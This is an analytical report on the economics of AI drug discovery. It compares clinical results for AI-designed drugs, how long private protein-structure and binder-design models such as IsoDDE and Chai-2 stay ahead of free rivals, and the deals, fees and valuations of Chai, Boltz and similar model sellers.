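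Iambic's drug IAM1363 blocks HER2, a protein that drives some breast and other cancers and that several approved drugs already target. In results from October 2025, tumours shrank enough to count as a partial response in 28% of patients whose tumours doctors could measure and assess. Some of these patients had already taken other HER2 drugs, which suggests that IAM1363 may offer something new. But the trial had no comparison group and was still recruiting in early 2026. Investors were enthusiastic, and Iambic's shares were up more than 50% two days after it priced its stock market listing, Bell reported.

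| Drug | Contribution of AI | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Target and molecule | Better lung function in a small Phase 2a trial |
| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Choice of disease for an existing drug | Fewer polyps, with no placebo comparison |
| VRG50635 (Verge) | Identifying the treatment approach | Missed its efficacy goal in Phase 1b |
| GB-0895 (Generate) | Molecule, against a proven target | Long half-life in Phase 1, now in Phase 3 |
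| IAM1363 (Iambic) | Molecule, against a proven target | Partial responses in 28% of evaluable patients |

None of these drugs tests whether AI can identify which patients with a disease are most likely to benefit. Roland found that only a small part of IQVIA's group used AI to choose a disease or a subset of patients. Choosing the right patients is one of the few ways a model could raise the Phase 2 success rate of an existing drug.

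The results in the table are more encouraging for companies that sell design models than for those that sell target predictions. Generate and Iambic made promising molecules against targets that drug companies already understood, which is what most customers want help with. But a promising Phase 1 result may not be worth much to the drug's owner if rivals have similar drugs. Absci's AI-designed antibody for bowel disease lasted longer in the body than the first drugs of its kind, yet Absci decided in November 2025 to stop funding its development and look for a partner.

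### The forecast for 2026

Endpoints News expected 11 leading AI start-ups to have 21 drugs in human trials by the end of 2026, up from eight a year earlier. It is unclear whether that has happened. Iambic planned to take two more drugs into trials during the year, and CHARM its first. Isomorphic Labs had expected to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025. By mid-2026, it had not named a drug candidate and had moved its target to the end of that year.

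Even if all 21 appeared, we would have to wait to learn much from them. If they entered Phase 1 in 2026 and passed it at IQVIA's 75% rate, and 30% of those then passed Phase 2, about five would have passed both phases by around 2031.

### Faster discovery or better drugs

The evidence that AI speeds up discovery is fairly strong, although most of it comes from the companies themselves. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. Exscientia completed the exploratory research on DSP-1181 in less than 12 months. Recursion took 18 months to get from a biological finding to a candidate for its cancer drug REC-1245.

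Companies tend to publicise their fastest projects and may measure from different starting points. These figures also leave out the time spent building the technology. Haque and Sai-Palm found a median of 6.5 years between a company's founding and its first Phase 1 trial. Even so, the time savings are probably too large for publicity alone to explain. Choosing a candidate 17 to 35 months sooner, as Insilico's figures imply, would be worth only about $4 million to $8 million in the earlier example.

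There is no good evidence yet on whether AI improves success in Phase 2. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take nearly 140 trials, and all the AI companies together have completed perhaps a dozen. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, warns against treating the drugs now in trials as evidence that AI raises success rates. That warning is right for Phase 2 but a little too strict for Phase 1.

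The industry's record therefore doesn't yet justify an AI company keeping its drugs through Phase 2. The case for paying for Phase 1 is better. If the company's molecules pass 75% of the time but buyers don't believe it, it can spend about $7 million on a trial and sell the drugs that pass at a higher price. A supplier of models could make the same argument to its customers, for whom an extra $17 million per candidate would easily justify a $3 million fee. But nearly all the trial results so far come from companies that own or co-own the drugs, and a customer has no particular reason to think another company's model would do as well.

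The clinical results also come from drugs designed with old models. At average trial lengths, a drug that finished Phase 2 in 2026 entered Phase 1 in about 2021, and chemists designed it before that. A drug designed with a 2026 model would normally finish Phase 2 in about 2034, so anyone selling that model today has to persuade customers with laboratory results.

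## What laboratory tests show about how scarce good models are

A company can charge a high price for a leading model only if the model is clearly better than its rivals and free copies, and laboratory tests can show whether it is. Most of the evidence is about models that predict how molecules fit together and models that design new proteins to bind a target.

### Free copies of AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein and any molecule attached to it, such as a drug or an antibody. Chemists can use the structure to see where a drug binds and which parts of the drug to change. But the model's licence allows only non-commercial use, so drug companies had a strong reason to want a similar model they could use commercially.

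Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, free for commercial use. Hui (2026), in *Chai Discovery*, describes its performance as similar to AlphaFold's. In November 2024, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* that their model matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a wide range of structures and took about a quarter as much computing time to train. For general use, AlphaFold 3 was therefore ahead for four to six months.

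The copies were much worse at antibodies, the large proteins used in many best-selling drugs. An antibody binds its target with flexible loops that can change shape in the process, which makes the fit hard to predict. On 334 antibody structures unlike those in the training data, AlphaFold 3 came close to laboratory accuracy 17% of the time. Boltz-2, the June 2025 successor to Boltz-1, did so 2% of the time, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Isomorphic ran that comparison itself, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* also places Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3.

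Free models have since caught up on antibodies too. In *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same 200 antibody structures, all newer than the models' training data, and counted how often the top-ranked prediction was at least roughly right.

| Model | Commercial use | Roughly right or better |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | Free | 64.0% |
| Protenix-v2 | Free | 60.5% |
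| ESMFold2 | Free | 54.0% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Not allowed | 53.5% |
| ESMFold2-fast | Free | 50.0% |

OpenDDE and Protenix-v2 did significantly better than AlphaFold 3. The difference between OpenDDE and Protenix-v2 could easily be due to chance. ESMFold2, which came out in May 2026, performed about as well as AlphaFold 3. Free models therefore took at most about two years to catch up with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, several times longer than they took on structures in general.

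The most accurate model in this test may not be the best one to buy or download. Ramon and colleagues also paired antibodies with the wrong targets and altered the points of contact between correct pairs. OpenDDE's confidence scores stayed fairly high for many of these false matches, and Protenix-v2 was better at rejecting them. A company screening thousands of designs might care more about rejecting false matches than about a few extra points of accuracy.

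### The lead IsoDDE opened and how much of it remains

Isomorphic Labs kept its next system private. IsoDDE is a set of models that the company's own chemists use. In February 2026 the company published results that were much better than AlphaFold 3's, but it did not explain how IsoDDE works (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

| Task | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Structures of small molecules bound to unfamiliar proteins | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
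| Antibody structures close to laboratory accuracy | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17% |
| Binding strength (correlation with measurements) | 0.85 | FEP+, a physics method: 0.78 |
| Finding places where a drug could bind (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | P2Rank, a free tool: 0.51 |

The binding-strength result matters most to companies that sell software, because FEP+ is one of Schrödinger's main products. But on a different set of molecules, the scores were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.72. All these tests compare predictions with measurements that already existed, and outsiders can't use IsoDDE to check the results.

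Five months later, Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, the free model that came top in Ramon and colleagues' test. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that OpenDDE matches IsoDDE's accuracy, but a chart in the same paper shows IsoDDE ahead. On the antibody structures in FoldBench, a public benchmark, the reported success rates are 47.9% for AlphaFold 3, 70.0% for OpenDDE and 75.6% for IsoDDE. By those figures, a free model closed four-fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE in five months.

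That is probably too generous. In Ramon and colleagues' independent test, OpenDDE beat AlphaFold 3 by about 10 points instead of 22, though they used different settings and many newer structures. OpenDDE also covered only part of what IsoDDE does. In July 2026 it predicted structures but not yet binding strength, which its developers planned to add. *Boltz-2* describes a free model that predicts binding strength, and Hui says the model came close to the physics methods in June 2025. Without an outside test of both, it is harder to say whether that model comes close to IsoDDE.

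### Small binding proteins

Many free protein design models have followed RFdiffusion and Chroma, the two that led AI Proteins to stop building its own. Most of these newer models can design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Early design projects had to test 10,000 to 100,000 candidates to find a few that worked, but recent ones need to test only tens or hundreds.

For a time, a private model looked much better than the free ones. Chai Discovery finished its next model, Chai-2, in June 2025. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, Boitreaud, Dent and colleagues (2025) reported that 75 of the 111 minibinders Chai-2 designed (68%) bound their targets. The model produced binders for all five targets, including TNF-alpha, an inflammatory protein for which they knew of no earlier computer-designed binder.

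The strongest evidence that free tools have caught up comes from an experiment with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two versions of Claude a list of targets, a long set of instructions and a budget for cloud computing. With no person involved in the design decisions, Claude chose where on each target to aim, installed free design models, ran them and picked 30 designs per target.

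Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins without seeing each other's results. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10–15% as typical for such projects. On one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition.

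Seven free design models each contributed at least 100 of the tested proteins, with hit rates from 22% to 43%. They included BoltzGen, which is related to Boltz-2, and the original RFdiffusion. Claude chose which model to use for which target and filtered all the designs with the same free prediction models, so the hit rates aren't a fair comparison of the seven. They do suggest that a customer could have lost access to any one of these models and still found binders.

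The computing budget was $10,000 for a project on one target and $50,000 for a project on 14, or about $3,600 per target. These figures exclude laboratory tests and the cost of running Claude. Even so, a supplier would struggle to charge hundreds of thousands of dollars for an ordinary minibinder when the alternative costs so little to run.

Claude was less reliable on hard targets. Its hit rate was 80% on one target but zero on another, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold. On TNF-alpha, one version of Claude found binders and the other found none. A private model that reliably solved hard targets could still be worth a lot, but a more basic commercial problem is that few drugs are minibinders.

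### Antibodies

Antibodies are harder to design and much more valuable. Boitreaud and colleagues write that before Chai-2, fewer than one in 1,000 computer-designed antibodies usually bound their target. They chose 52 targets with no antibody in the public database of protein structures, and tested up to 20 Chai-2 designs per target in each of two simplified antibody formats. Of the 701 designs, 109 (15.5%) bound, and 26 of the 52 targets had at least one binder.

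Chai-2's results varied widely between targets. If every design had the average 15.5% chance of binding, testing 13 designs per target, the average number tested, would have produced a binder for roughly 90% of targets. Chai-2 produced one for only 50%, so some targets were easy for it and others were close to impossible. A drug company with an easy target can make up for a model's lower hit rate by testing 40 designs instead of 20, but a higher average hit rate may not help with a difficult target.

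The definition of a hit also varies. The Chai-2 team counted a design as a hit if its sensor signal on meeting the target was more than 0.1 nanometres above background and more than three times background. Most of these screening tests used a single concentration of 5 or 10 micromolar, high enough to detect quite weak binding. The highest concentration in the Claude experiment was 1 micromolar, so a weak binder could pass Chai's test and fail Anthropic's. The Chai-2 team doesn't name the laboratory that did the work.

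Other companies and a nonprofit soon reported similar or better numbers.

| Model | Date | Access | What the developer tested | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | June 2025 | Paid | 701 designs, 52 targets with no known antibody structure | 15.5% |
| JAM-2 (Nabla Bio) | November 2025 | Private | More than 923 designs | 39% in one format |
| ESMFold2 (Biohub) | May 2026 | Free | Five well-studied targets | 15–29% |
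| Chai-3 | June 2026 | Paid | Undisclosed | About double its predecessor's |

Nabla's 39% is for single-domain antibodies, a small and relatively easy format in which Chai-2 scored 20%. ESMFold2's result is the most awkward for anyone selling access to a model, because Biohub, the nonprofit that EvolutionaryScale joined, gives ESMFold2 away and its hit rates overlap with Chai-2's. But Biohub chose five well-known targets, including PD-L1, which several approved cancer drugs already block. These are probably easier than Chai's 52, so the free model may not have caught up as fully as the table suggests.

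Chai may also have moved ahead again. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Pfizer Licenses Chai Discovery’s AI Platform for Drug Research* reports that Chai-3 doubles its predecessor's success rate, which would mean about 30% if Chai used the same test. Without the number of designs, the targets and the binding threshold, readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a better model and how much from an easier test. Pfizer, which licensed the model, may have seen data that Chai hasn't published.

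### Why a binder is not yet a drug

Binding its target is one of many tests a protein must pass to become a drug. The protein may bind too weakly. Drug developers often want binding tighter than 1 nanomolar, and Chai-2's successful designs ranged from under 1 nanomolar to 3.5 micromolar, a more than 3,000-fold difference in strength. The protein may also bind a part of the target where it has no useful effect. Biohub's PD-L1 designs did better than most on this point because they restored immune cell activity in the laboratory.

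An antibody drug also needs good developability, meaning that a factory can make it, it stays stable in storage, it doesn't clump, and a concentrated dose is thin enough to inject. Boitreaud and colleagues estimated some of these properties by computer and found that Chai-2's designs looked similar to existing antibodies. They measured very few of these properties in the laboratory, and wrote that they still needed to test stability, clumping and thickness. They also tested only antibody fragments, which can behave differently from the full-length form that most antibody drugs use.

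Small molecules face the same problem with ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). Reverie spent far longer on ADMET than on finding potent molecules. IsoDDE's published results cover structures, binding strength and binding sites, none of which would have solved Reverie's ADMET problems.

The fairest way to judge predictions of ADMET or developability is a blind test, in which entrants submit predictions before seeing the measurements. None of the reports on Chai-2, IsoDDE, OpenDDE or Claude includes such a test. Rapid progress in predicting binding therefore doesn't show that predictions of these other properties have improved as quickly, and the existing gap between them may have widened. That could be an opportunity for a company selling models, because free tools have made binding predictions plentiful, and a model that clearly beat the others at predicting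 liver toxicity or antibody stability would be scarcer.

### Possible sources of a lasting lead

Private data mattered less for predicting structures than one might expect. All five models in Ramon and colleagues' test were trained on laboratory structures that were public by September 2021. OpenDDE beat AlphaFold 3 without newer laboratory structures, by using a larger network and extra training on structures that other models had predicted. When IsoDDE came out, Gabriele Corso of Boltz told Scientific American that he doubted private data was essential to its lead. Boltz competes with Isomorphic, but OpenDDE's results a few months later fit his view.

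Private data probably matter more for ADMET and developability, because drug companies keep most of their measurements to themselves. This may not help model sellers much, though. Hui reports that Chai is training exclusive models on Eli Lilly's data, so Chai can't sell those models to anyone else.

Legal restrictions can also protect a company's lead over competitors. The University of Washington gave Xaira an exclusive license to the training code for RFantibody, an antibody design model from the group behind RFdiffusion. Universities could release fewer free models in future.

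Computing power is becoming a bigger obstacle to building good models. Most of OpenDDE's training ran on 400 graphics processors at once, and its developers found that larger training runs gave better antibody predictions. In *Chai Discovery's Bitter Lesson*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, one of Chai's investors, the company's founders also argue that drug design improves mainly with more data, bigger models and more computing. But the OpenDDE results also showed diminishing returns, so a rival with half the training budget may not fall far behind.

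A company may gain a smaller advantage by getting better at choosing among a model's predictions. OpenDDE makes several predictions for each antibody and ranks them. On FoldBench, its top-ranked prediction was roughly right 70% of the time, but at least one of its predictions was roughly right 82% of the time. A company with a better ranking method could gain up to 12 percentage points without training a new structure model, but so could anyone who copied the method.

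Laboratory feedback helps a company learn which designs fail. Chai's full cycle from design to test result took about two weeks. Anyone can now pay Adaptyv to test proteins at that speed, which makes basic testing a generic asset in Teece's sense. A company that tested thousands of designs and kept the results private could still gain a useful advantage, but public data are growing too. The two largest public collections held about 770 computer-designed binders, and Anthropic released another 354 together, along with all the designs that failed.

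Ease of use has been one of the better reasons to pay for access to free models, as OpenProtein's customers do. The Claude experiment weakens this reason, because an AI agent installed and ran tools that biologists find difficult. An expert had to write about 16,000 words of instructions first, but Anthropic has published them. Large drug companies will still want security, support and software that fits their existing systems, and may pay well for it, but they would be paying for good software, which many companies can write.

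### How long leads have lasted

The release dates allow a rough estimate of how long it takes others to match a leading model.

| Leading result | Date | What came close | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3, general structures | May 2024 | Chai-1 and Boltz-1, free | 4–6 months |
| AlphaFold 3, antibody structures | May 2024 | ESMFold2, free | At most 24 months |
| Chai-2, antibody design | June 2025 | JAM-2, private | 5 months |
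| Chai-2, antibodies and minibinders | June 2025 | ESMFold2, free | About 11 months |
| IsoDDE, antibody structures | February 2026 | OpenDDE, free, but still behind | More than 5 months |

Most leads have lasted between four months and a year, with antibody structures as the exception. Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and the dates are uncertain. The real leads could be longer, because a company may use a model or show it to customers months before announcing it, and developers of free models pick their own tests and may declare a tie too early. The leads could also be shorter, because a free model may have been good enough for months before anyone tested it properly.

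An 11-month lead can still be worth paying for. In the earlier example, reaching a drug candidate one year sooner was worth about $3 million to its owner. A customer who expected an equally good free model in 11 months should therefore pay at most about $3 million per candidate for access today, and less if older laboratory methods could find an antibody in the meantime. With ten suitable programmes, the limit would be close to $30 million.

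The seller can't collect that sum repeatedly for the same model. Chai released Chai-3 a year after Chai-2, and the free ESMFold2 came out a month before Chai-3. To keep its prices up, a company like Chai has to produce a clearly better model about once a year and pay for the research whether or not it succeeds.

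## Companies selling models since 2024

If a leading model stays ahead of free ones for only months, a company that sells access to it needs customers who will keep paying for each new version. Chai Discovery and Boltz are testing whether enough such customers exist. Neither has drugs of its own, and both work with several of the world's largest drug companies. Most of the evidence on this question comes from deal announcements, funding rounds and people with a financial stake in the two companies.

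### Chai's six customers

Chai gives away its first model, Chai-1, and charges drug companies for the newer ones. It announced deals with six drug companies between January and October 2026.

| Customer | Month | What Chai supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January | Its models, plus a custom model trained on Lilly's data |
| Pfizer | June | Early access to Chai-3, plus a custom model trained on Pfizer's data |
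| Novartis | July | Its latest models, for several antibody programmes |
| argenx | July | Early access to its platform |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | August | Models for predicting structures and designing antibodies |
| GSK | October | Its models, after tests in GSK's own laboratory |

The GSK sale is the best documented. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽* (2026), a Chinese news article, the GSK research executive Christopher Austin met Chai's managers in September 2025 after reading the Chai-2 paper. He found the paper impressive but didn't believe it. In February GSK started its own test, on targets that interested it and that it thought the model could handle. Chai supplied only the protein sequences, and GSK made and tested the proteins. GSK found binders for every target, and the results were better than Austin had expected. dpa-AFX's *Chai Discovery Collaborates With GSK For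 AI Integration* (2026) reports that the two companies announced their deal in October.

A test like this does much to solve Arrow's problem of selling something the buyer can't judge, but it is slow. GSK took 13 months from the first meeting to the deal. Novartis followed Chai's progress for more than a year before signing, according to The Pharma Letter's *Chai Discovery expands AI antibody work with Novartis* (2026). Reverie needed 18 months to sell its partnership to Roche, so a much stronger model has not made large drug companies buy much faster.

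Chai has about 40 staff, nearly all researchers, and no sales team. That may be enough to serve a few very large customers. In June, Chai was in talks with more than 15 drug companies. It also reaches small biotech companies through Lilly TuneLab, where some can try its minibinder design tools for free. According to Chai's announcement, they need a paid licence to develop or test the designs further.

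### The custom model for Lilly

Chai Discovery said in January that it would train a model on Lilly's data "exclusively for use by Lilly". Chai's general models learned mostly from public protein structures, which show how antibodies bind but not whether they are easy to manufacture or likely to provoke an immune reaction. Hui cites a former director at Absci who estimated that public collections hold fewer than 1,000 measurements of immune reactions to antibodies, while a good model would need more than 10,000. Large drug companies have decades of private results. Chai can train its general model further on Lilly's results so that the model favours designs similar to antibodies that did well in Lilly's laboratories.

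Lilly gets a model that its competitors can't buy and that free models can't easily match. Chai gets a customer with a reason to stay, although Lilly could give the same data to another supplier later.

Custom work is also hard to expand. Hui warns of a "services trap", in which Chai needs a separate team of engineers for each customer's model and gradually turns into a contract research organisation. If each custom model occupied four people, ten customers would take up Chai's entire staff, leaving nobody to improve the general model that attracted the customers.

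Chai and Lilly announced no payment terms, but Hui reports that Lilly pays an annual fee in the "mid-eight figures", which would be roughly $50 million. If that is right, Lilly pays Chai about 12 times what Schrödinger gets from an average top-20 drug company.

Such a fee could make sense for Lilly. Hui puts the cost of a conventional screening campaign for antibodies at $500,000 to $2 million. Suppose Chai's models save $1 million of that on each programme and also deliver a candidate one year sooner, which was worth about $3 million in the earlier example. Lilly would then recover the fee by using the models on 13 programmes a year. A company as large as Lilly might manage that, but one that starts two antibody programmes a year shouldn't pay more than $8 million. Chai would therefore struggle to find many customers willing to pay what Lilly reportedly does.

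### Whether Chai shares in its customers' drugs

Nothing public shows that any of the six contracts includes milestone payments or royalties. Chai mentioned neither when it announced its deals with Lilly and with Bristol Myers Squibb (Chai Discovery, 2026). It didn't disclose the financial terms of the Novartis deal or, according to The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer signs AI drug discovery license with Chai Discovery* (2026), those of the Pfizer licence.

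Hui, describing the industry rather than Chai's contracts, says that agreements of this kind typically include a royalty of 0.5–5% of sales. The lack of a headline value is only weak evidence that Chai earns mainly fees, since Schrödinger's deal with Simcere had no published value either and does include royalties.

A 0.5–5% royalty on a drug with annual sales of $1 billion would bring in $5 million to $50 million a year. Lilly's reported fee would equal the top of that range, and Chai wouldn't have to wait a decade or depend on a trial to receive it. But unless the contracts include royalties, Chai can benefit from a customer's success only by charging more at renewal.

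Other AI companies have kept a financial stake in the drugs. Nabla Bio, whose JAM-2 model competes with Chai's, signed a partnership with Takeda in October 2025. It includes upfront and research payments in the tens of millions of dollars, and later payments could exceed $1 billion. Lilly made a much larger agreement with Insilico in March 2026, described in Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026). Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to the potential medicines, and Insilico can receive $115 million upfront, plus milestone payments and royalties.

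If the reported fee of $50 million a year is accurate and Lilly renews, Chai would collect $115 million from Lilly in a little over two years, and it could sell its general models to Lilly's competitors in the meantime. On cash alone, selling access would then compare surprisingly well with selling drug candidates.

### Boltz and payment by use

Boltz began with free models. Boltz-1, Boltz-2 and the design model BoltzGen are all free for commercial use, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen*. In *Science at the speed of inference*, an essay on the website of its investor a16z, Boltz says that more than 100,000 scientists use the models, including some at each of the 20 largest drug companies.

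Boltz started charging in stages. In January 2026 it launched Boltz Lab, which gives scientists AI agents for designing molecules. TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost* reports that the company announced a $28 million funding round and a partnership with Pfizer on the same day. Hui says Boltz will build models for Pfizer's exclusive use. In June, Boltz released its first models that are not free to download, BoltzMol-1 for small molecules and BoltzProt-1 for proteins. Customers pay for them by the "molecular token", a unit of the information the models process.

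A prediction for one small molecule costs 2.5 cents, according to *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1, and the Boltz API are live on Tamarind*, a blog post by Tamarind Bio, which offers Boltz's models on its own site. At that price, the $2,000 that Reverie paid to make one molecule would buy 80,000 predictions. Boltz would have to sell two billion predictions a year to earn $50 million.

That volume is more plausible because Boltz designed the service for AI agents, which can request thousands of predictions without a person entering each one. Complete design jobs may also cost more than single predictions, and large drug companies can sign separate contracts. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, runs Boltz's models on its own computers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026).

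In November Boltz raised another $110 million. Dogum reports that Boltz announced partnerships with six of the 20 largest drug companies and said that token use by paying customers had increased 50-fold since June. Nexithon Technologies says that all six pay for the platform, but a partnership can also be a trial.

The 50-fold increase is hard to interpret because Boltz began selling tokens only in June and has published neither the starting figure nor its revenue. If customers spent $10,000 that month, 50 times as much would be $500,000 a month, or $6 million a year, whereas a starting figure of $200,000 would give $120 million a year. Large customers may also pay less per token as they use more.

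Boltz is better placed than Chai to serve many small customers, which is the right strategy under the theory of specialist suppliers. Thousands of biotech companies already know its free models, and a company that needs only a few thousand predictions can buy them without negotiating a contract. But every customer can go back to the free versions. Nexithon Technologies describes Boltz's protection from competitors as "real but shallow", because Boltz's paid models must stay measurably better than the ones it gave away.

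Boltz is also working on ADMET, where good predictions are scarcer. Business Standard's *Excelra's GOSTAR™ Powers Boltz's AI Models for Drug Discovery* (2026), a press release, reports that Boltz trains part of BoltzMol-1 on measurements of how well compounds dissolve and pass through a layer of gut cells. Chemists can use the predictions to discard poor compounds before buying or making them. The data come from a commercial supplier, so Boltz's rivals can probably buy them too.

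### Cradle and Noetik

Cradle sells subscriptions to software for protein engineering, which means improving a protein by changing its sequence. According to PharmaVoice, a researcher starts with a target, a binder or a collection of binders, and the software proposes a batch of proteins to test. The software is designed to balance conflicting requirements, since a change that makes a protein bind more tightly may also make it less stable. Cradle's product is therefore closer to the slow, later work that held up Reverie's programmes than to the search for a first binder.

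Novo Nordisk has used Cradle to look for successors to its obesity and diabetes drugs. Mishal Patel, who oversees AI there, said that having a good model is different from getting it to work in real drug discovery. That supports Cradle's approach of selling a finished tool instead of a bare model. Cradle raised $73 million in late 2024 but publishes no revenue or renewal figures, so outsiders can't tell how well its subscriptions sell.

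Cradle's chief executive, Stef van Grieken, is frank about what the software can't do: "There are no protein models today that know about disease."

Noetik's models are meant to help predict which cancer treatments will work in patients, and GSK agreed to license them in January 2026. GSK pays annual fees for access, according to 1stOncology (2026). 1stOncology's *Noetik Achieves First Milestone in Landmark GSK Collaboration* reports that the deal also includes $50 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments.

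Noetik earned its first milestone by delivering software that passed agreed tests, whereas most milestones in drug discovery depend on a drug's progress. The licence is also non-exclusive and covers only lung and colorectal cancer, so Noetik can sell the same models to GSK's competitors. The deal is the clearest public example of a large drug company paying tens of millions of dollars for a model. It isn't evidence that the model's predictions are right, which GSK will learn only from results in patients.

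### Why EvolutionaryScale left the market

Alexander Rives, who had led Meta's protein research, founded EvolutionaryScale in 2023. The company raised $142 million the next year, more than Boltz has raised in total. It is best known for designing a new fluorescent protein with a model called ESM3. In November 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, acquired the team for an undisclosed sum, and the researchers joined its science organisation, Biohub.

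Weak technology is an unlikely explanation, because about six months later the team's new employer released ESMFold2, the free model that came close to Chai-2 at designing antibodies.

The difference in products may explain more. EvolutionaryScale's fluorescent protein was an impressive demonstration, but a drug company is more likely to pay for antibodies against its own targets, which Chai offered from 2025. EvolutionaryScale's models were also very general, so customers had to work out how to use them in a drug programme, whereas Cradle and Chai sell tools for particular jobs.

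Timing probably mattered as well. Chai announced its first large customer two months after EvolutionaryScale's team left the market. Another year of funding might have let EvolutionaryScale sell to the same buyers, but the company would have needed a lot of computing power to keep up in the meantime. Neither side has published the company's sales or the price of the acquisition, so these explanations remain guesses.

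The outcome was also bad for the remaining sellers. EvolutionaryScale's researchers now work for a nonprofit that gives their models away, so Chai and Boltz have to compete with those models. When a drug maker fails, by contrast, its rivals usually have one fewer competitor.

### Whether drug companies have changed their minds

Chai's founders and investors exaggerate when they present the recent deals as a break with a past in which drug companies refused to pay for discovery software. All 20 of the largest drug companies already buy from Schrödinger, and Pfizer paid Incyte for gene data in the 1990s. But drug companies did refuse to pay much for unproven models from start-ups, as Reverie found.

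Young suppliers now seem able to charge much more. Lilly's reported fee and the Noetik deal are many times larger than the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year that Gupta thought a large customer might pay. Joshua Meier, Chai's chief executive, argues that AI now creates so much more value in drug discovery that old assumptions about business models no longer hold. Meier gains if people believe this, but GSK's laboratory results give his argument some support.

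Another explanation is that buyers became more capable. Scale Venture Partners' *The future of biological foundation models and value creation* (2025) notes that DeepMind released its earlier model, AlphaFold 2, for free, without a sales team to install it. Drug companies had to hire people who could run such models, and those people can now test and use a start-up's software. This makes selling easier, but they can also run free models, so sellers may not be able to keep their prices high.

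Customers are buying from several suppliers at once. Pfizer has agreements for custom models with both Boltz and Chai. Bristol Myers Squibb uses Chai, Boltz and Schrödinger's AI agent, Bunsen. This suggests that the market has room for more than one seller and that no seller has locked in its customers. A company that runs two models side by side can easily see which contract is worth renewing. Austin said that GSK had looked at every company doing AI protein design and was very selective, so a seller with a good model may still not get a contract.

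Demand is also narrower than the number of deals suggests. Most of Chai's customers are among the largest drug companies in the United States and Europe. Wallstreetcn argues that Chinese companies are much less likely to become customers, because they rarely pay for software and mostly work on proven targets, where ordinary methods are good enough. Relying on a few very large buyers was the least favourable case in the earlier example of specialist suppliers.

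Some companies with strong models still prefer not to sell access. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 and still signs partnerships that pay milestones and royalties. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said that month, "We're not selling access to the models". The company has enough money to sell access if it thought that was the better business, so its choice is some evidence in favour of keeping a share in the drugs.

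### What the investors are paying for

The most visible signs of success at these companies are signed contracts and high valuations, which are weak evidence that customers will stay or that the business makes money.

| | Chai | Boltz | Cradle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $600 million | $138 million | More than $100 million |
| Latest valuation | $3.8 billion | Not public | Not public |
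| Customers | Six drug companies announced in 2026 | Partnerships with six of the 20 largest drug companies | Include Novo Nordisk |
| Revenue | Reported fee of about $50 million a year from Lilly, otherwise not public | Use up 50-fold, but no dollar figure | Not public |
| Renewals | Too early, since the Lilly deal dates from January | Too early for the models released in June | Not public |
| Profit | Not public | Not public | Not public |

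Chai raised $400 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $3.8 billion, almost three times its value seven months earlier. Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models* (2026) reports that partners at Index Ventures, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia Capital all cited drug companies' use of its models. Chai plans to spend the money on data, computing power and engineers, according to Fenwick, its law firm for the round.

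The stock market values Schrödinger at almost ten times its 2025 revenue. Investors have valued Chai at $3.8 billion, which at the same ratio would require revenue of about $400 million a year, or eight customers paying as much as Lilly reportedly does. If Chai's other five customers pay $4 million each, like Schrödinger's largest ones, its revenue is about $70 million a year and its valuation is more than 50 times that.

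For the investors who bought in July to triple their money, Chai would have to be worth at least $11.4 billion. At Schrödinger's ratio of value to revenue, that means revenue of about $1.2 billion a year, or 24 customers paying as much as Lilly. Even signing all of the top 20 drug companies at that price would not be enough. A fast-growing company can have a higher ratio than Schrödinger, so Chai may need less revenue than this, but it would still have to become several times larger than any earlier seller of drug design software.

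Earlier investors have done very well on paper. Hui gives a valuation of $550 million for Chai's August 2025 round. If the published valuations include the money raised in each round, shares bought in that round would be worth about 5.5 times what the investor paid less than a year earlier, after allowing for the new shares sold since. That would put the deal in the top tenth of venture investments, but only if the investor could sell at July's price. As with Millennium, early investors could make a fortune even if the original business never becomes profitable.

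Index Ventures' *Transforming Biology From Science To Engineering* cites commitments to Chai from three of the largest drug companies within months as evidence of how fast the technology is moving "from promise to practice". Index led the July round and also owns part of Cradle, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. The deals show that large companies want to use the models, but only renewals will show that the models are worth the price.

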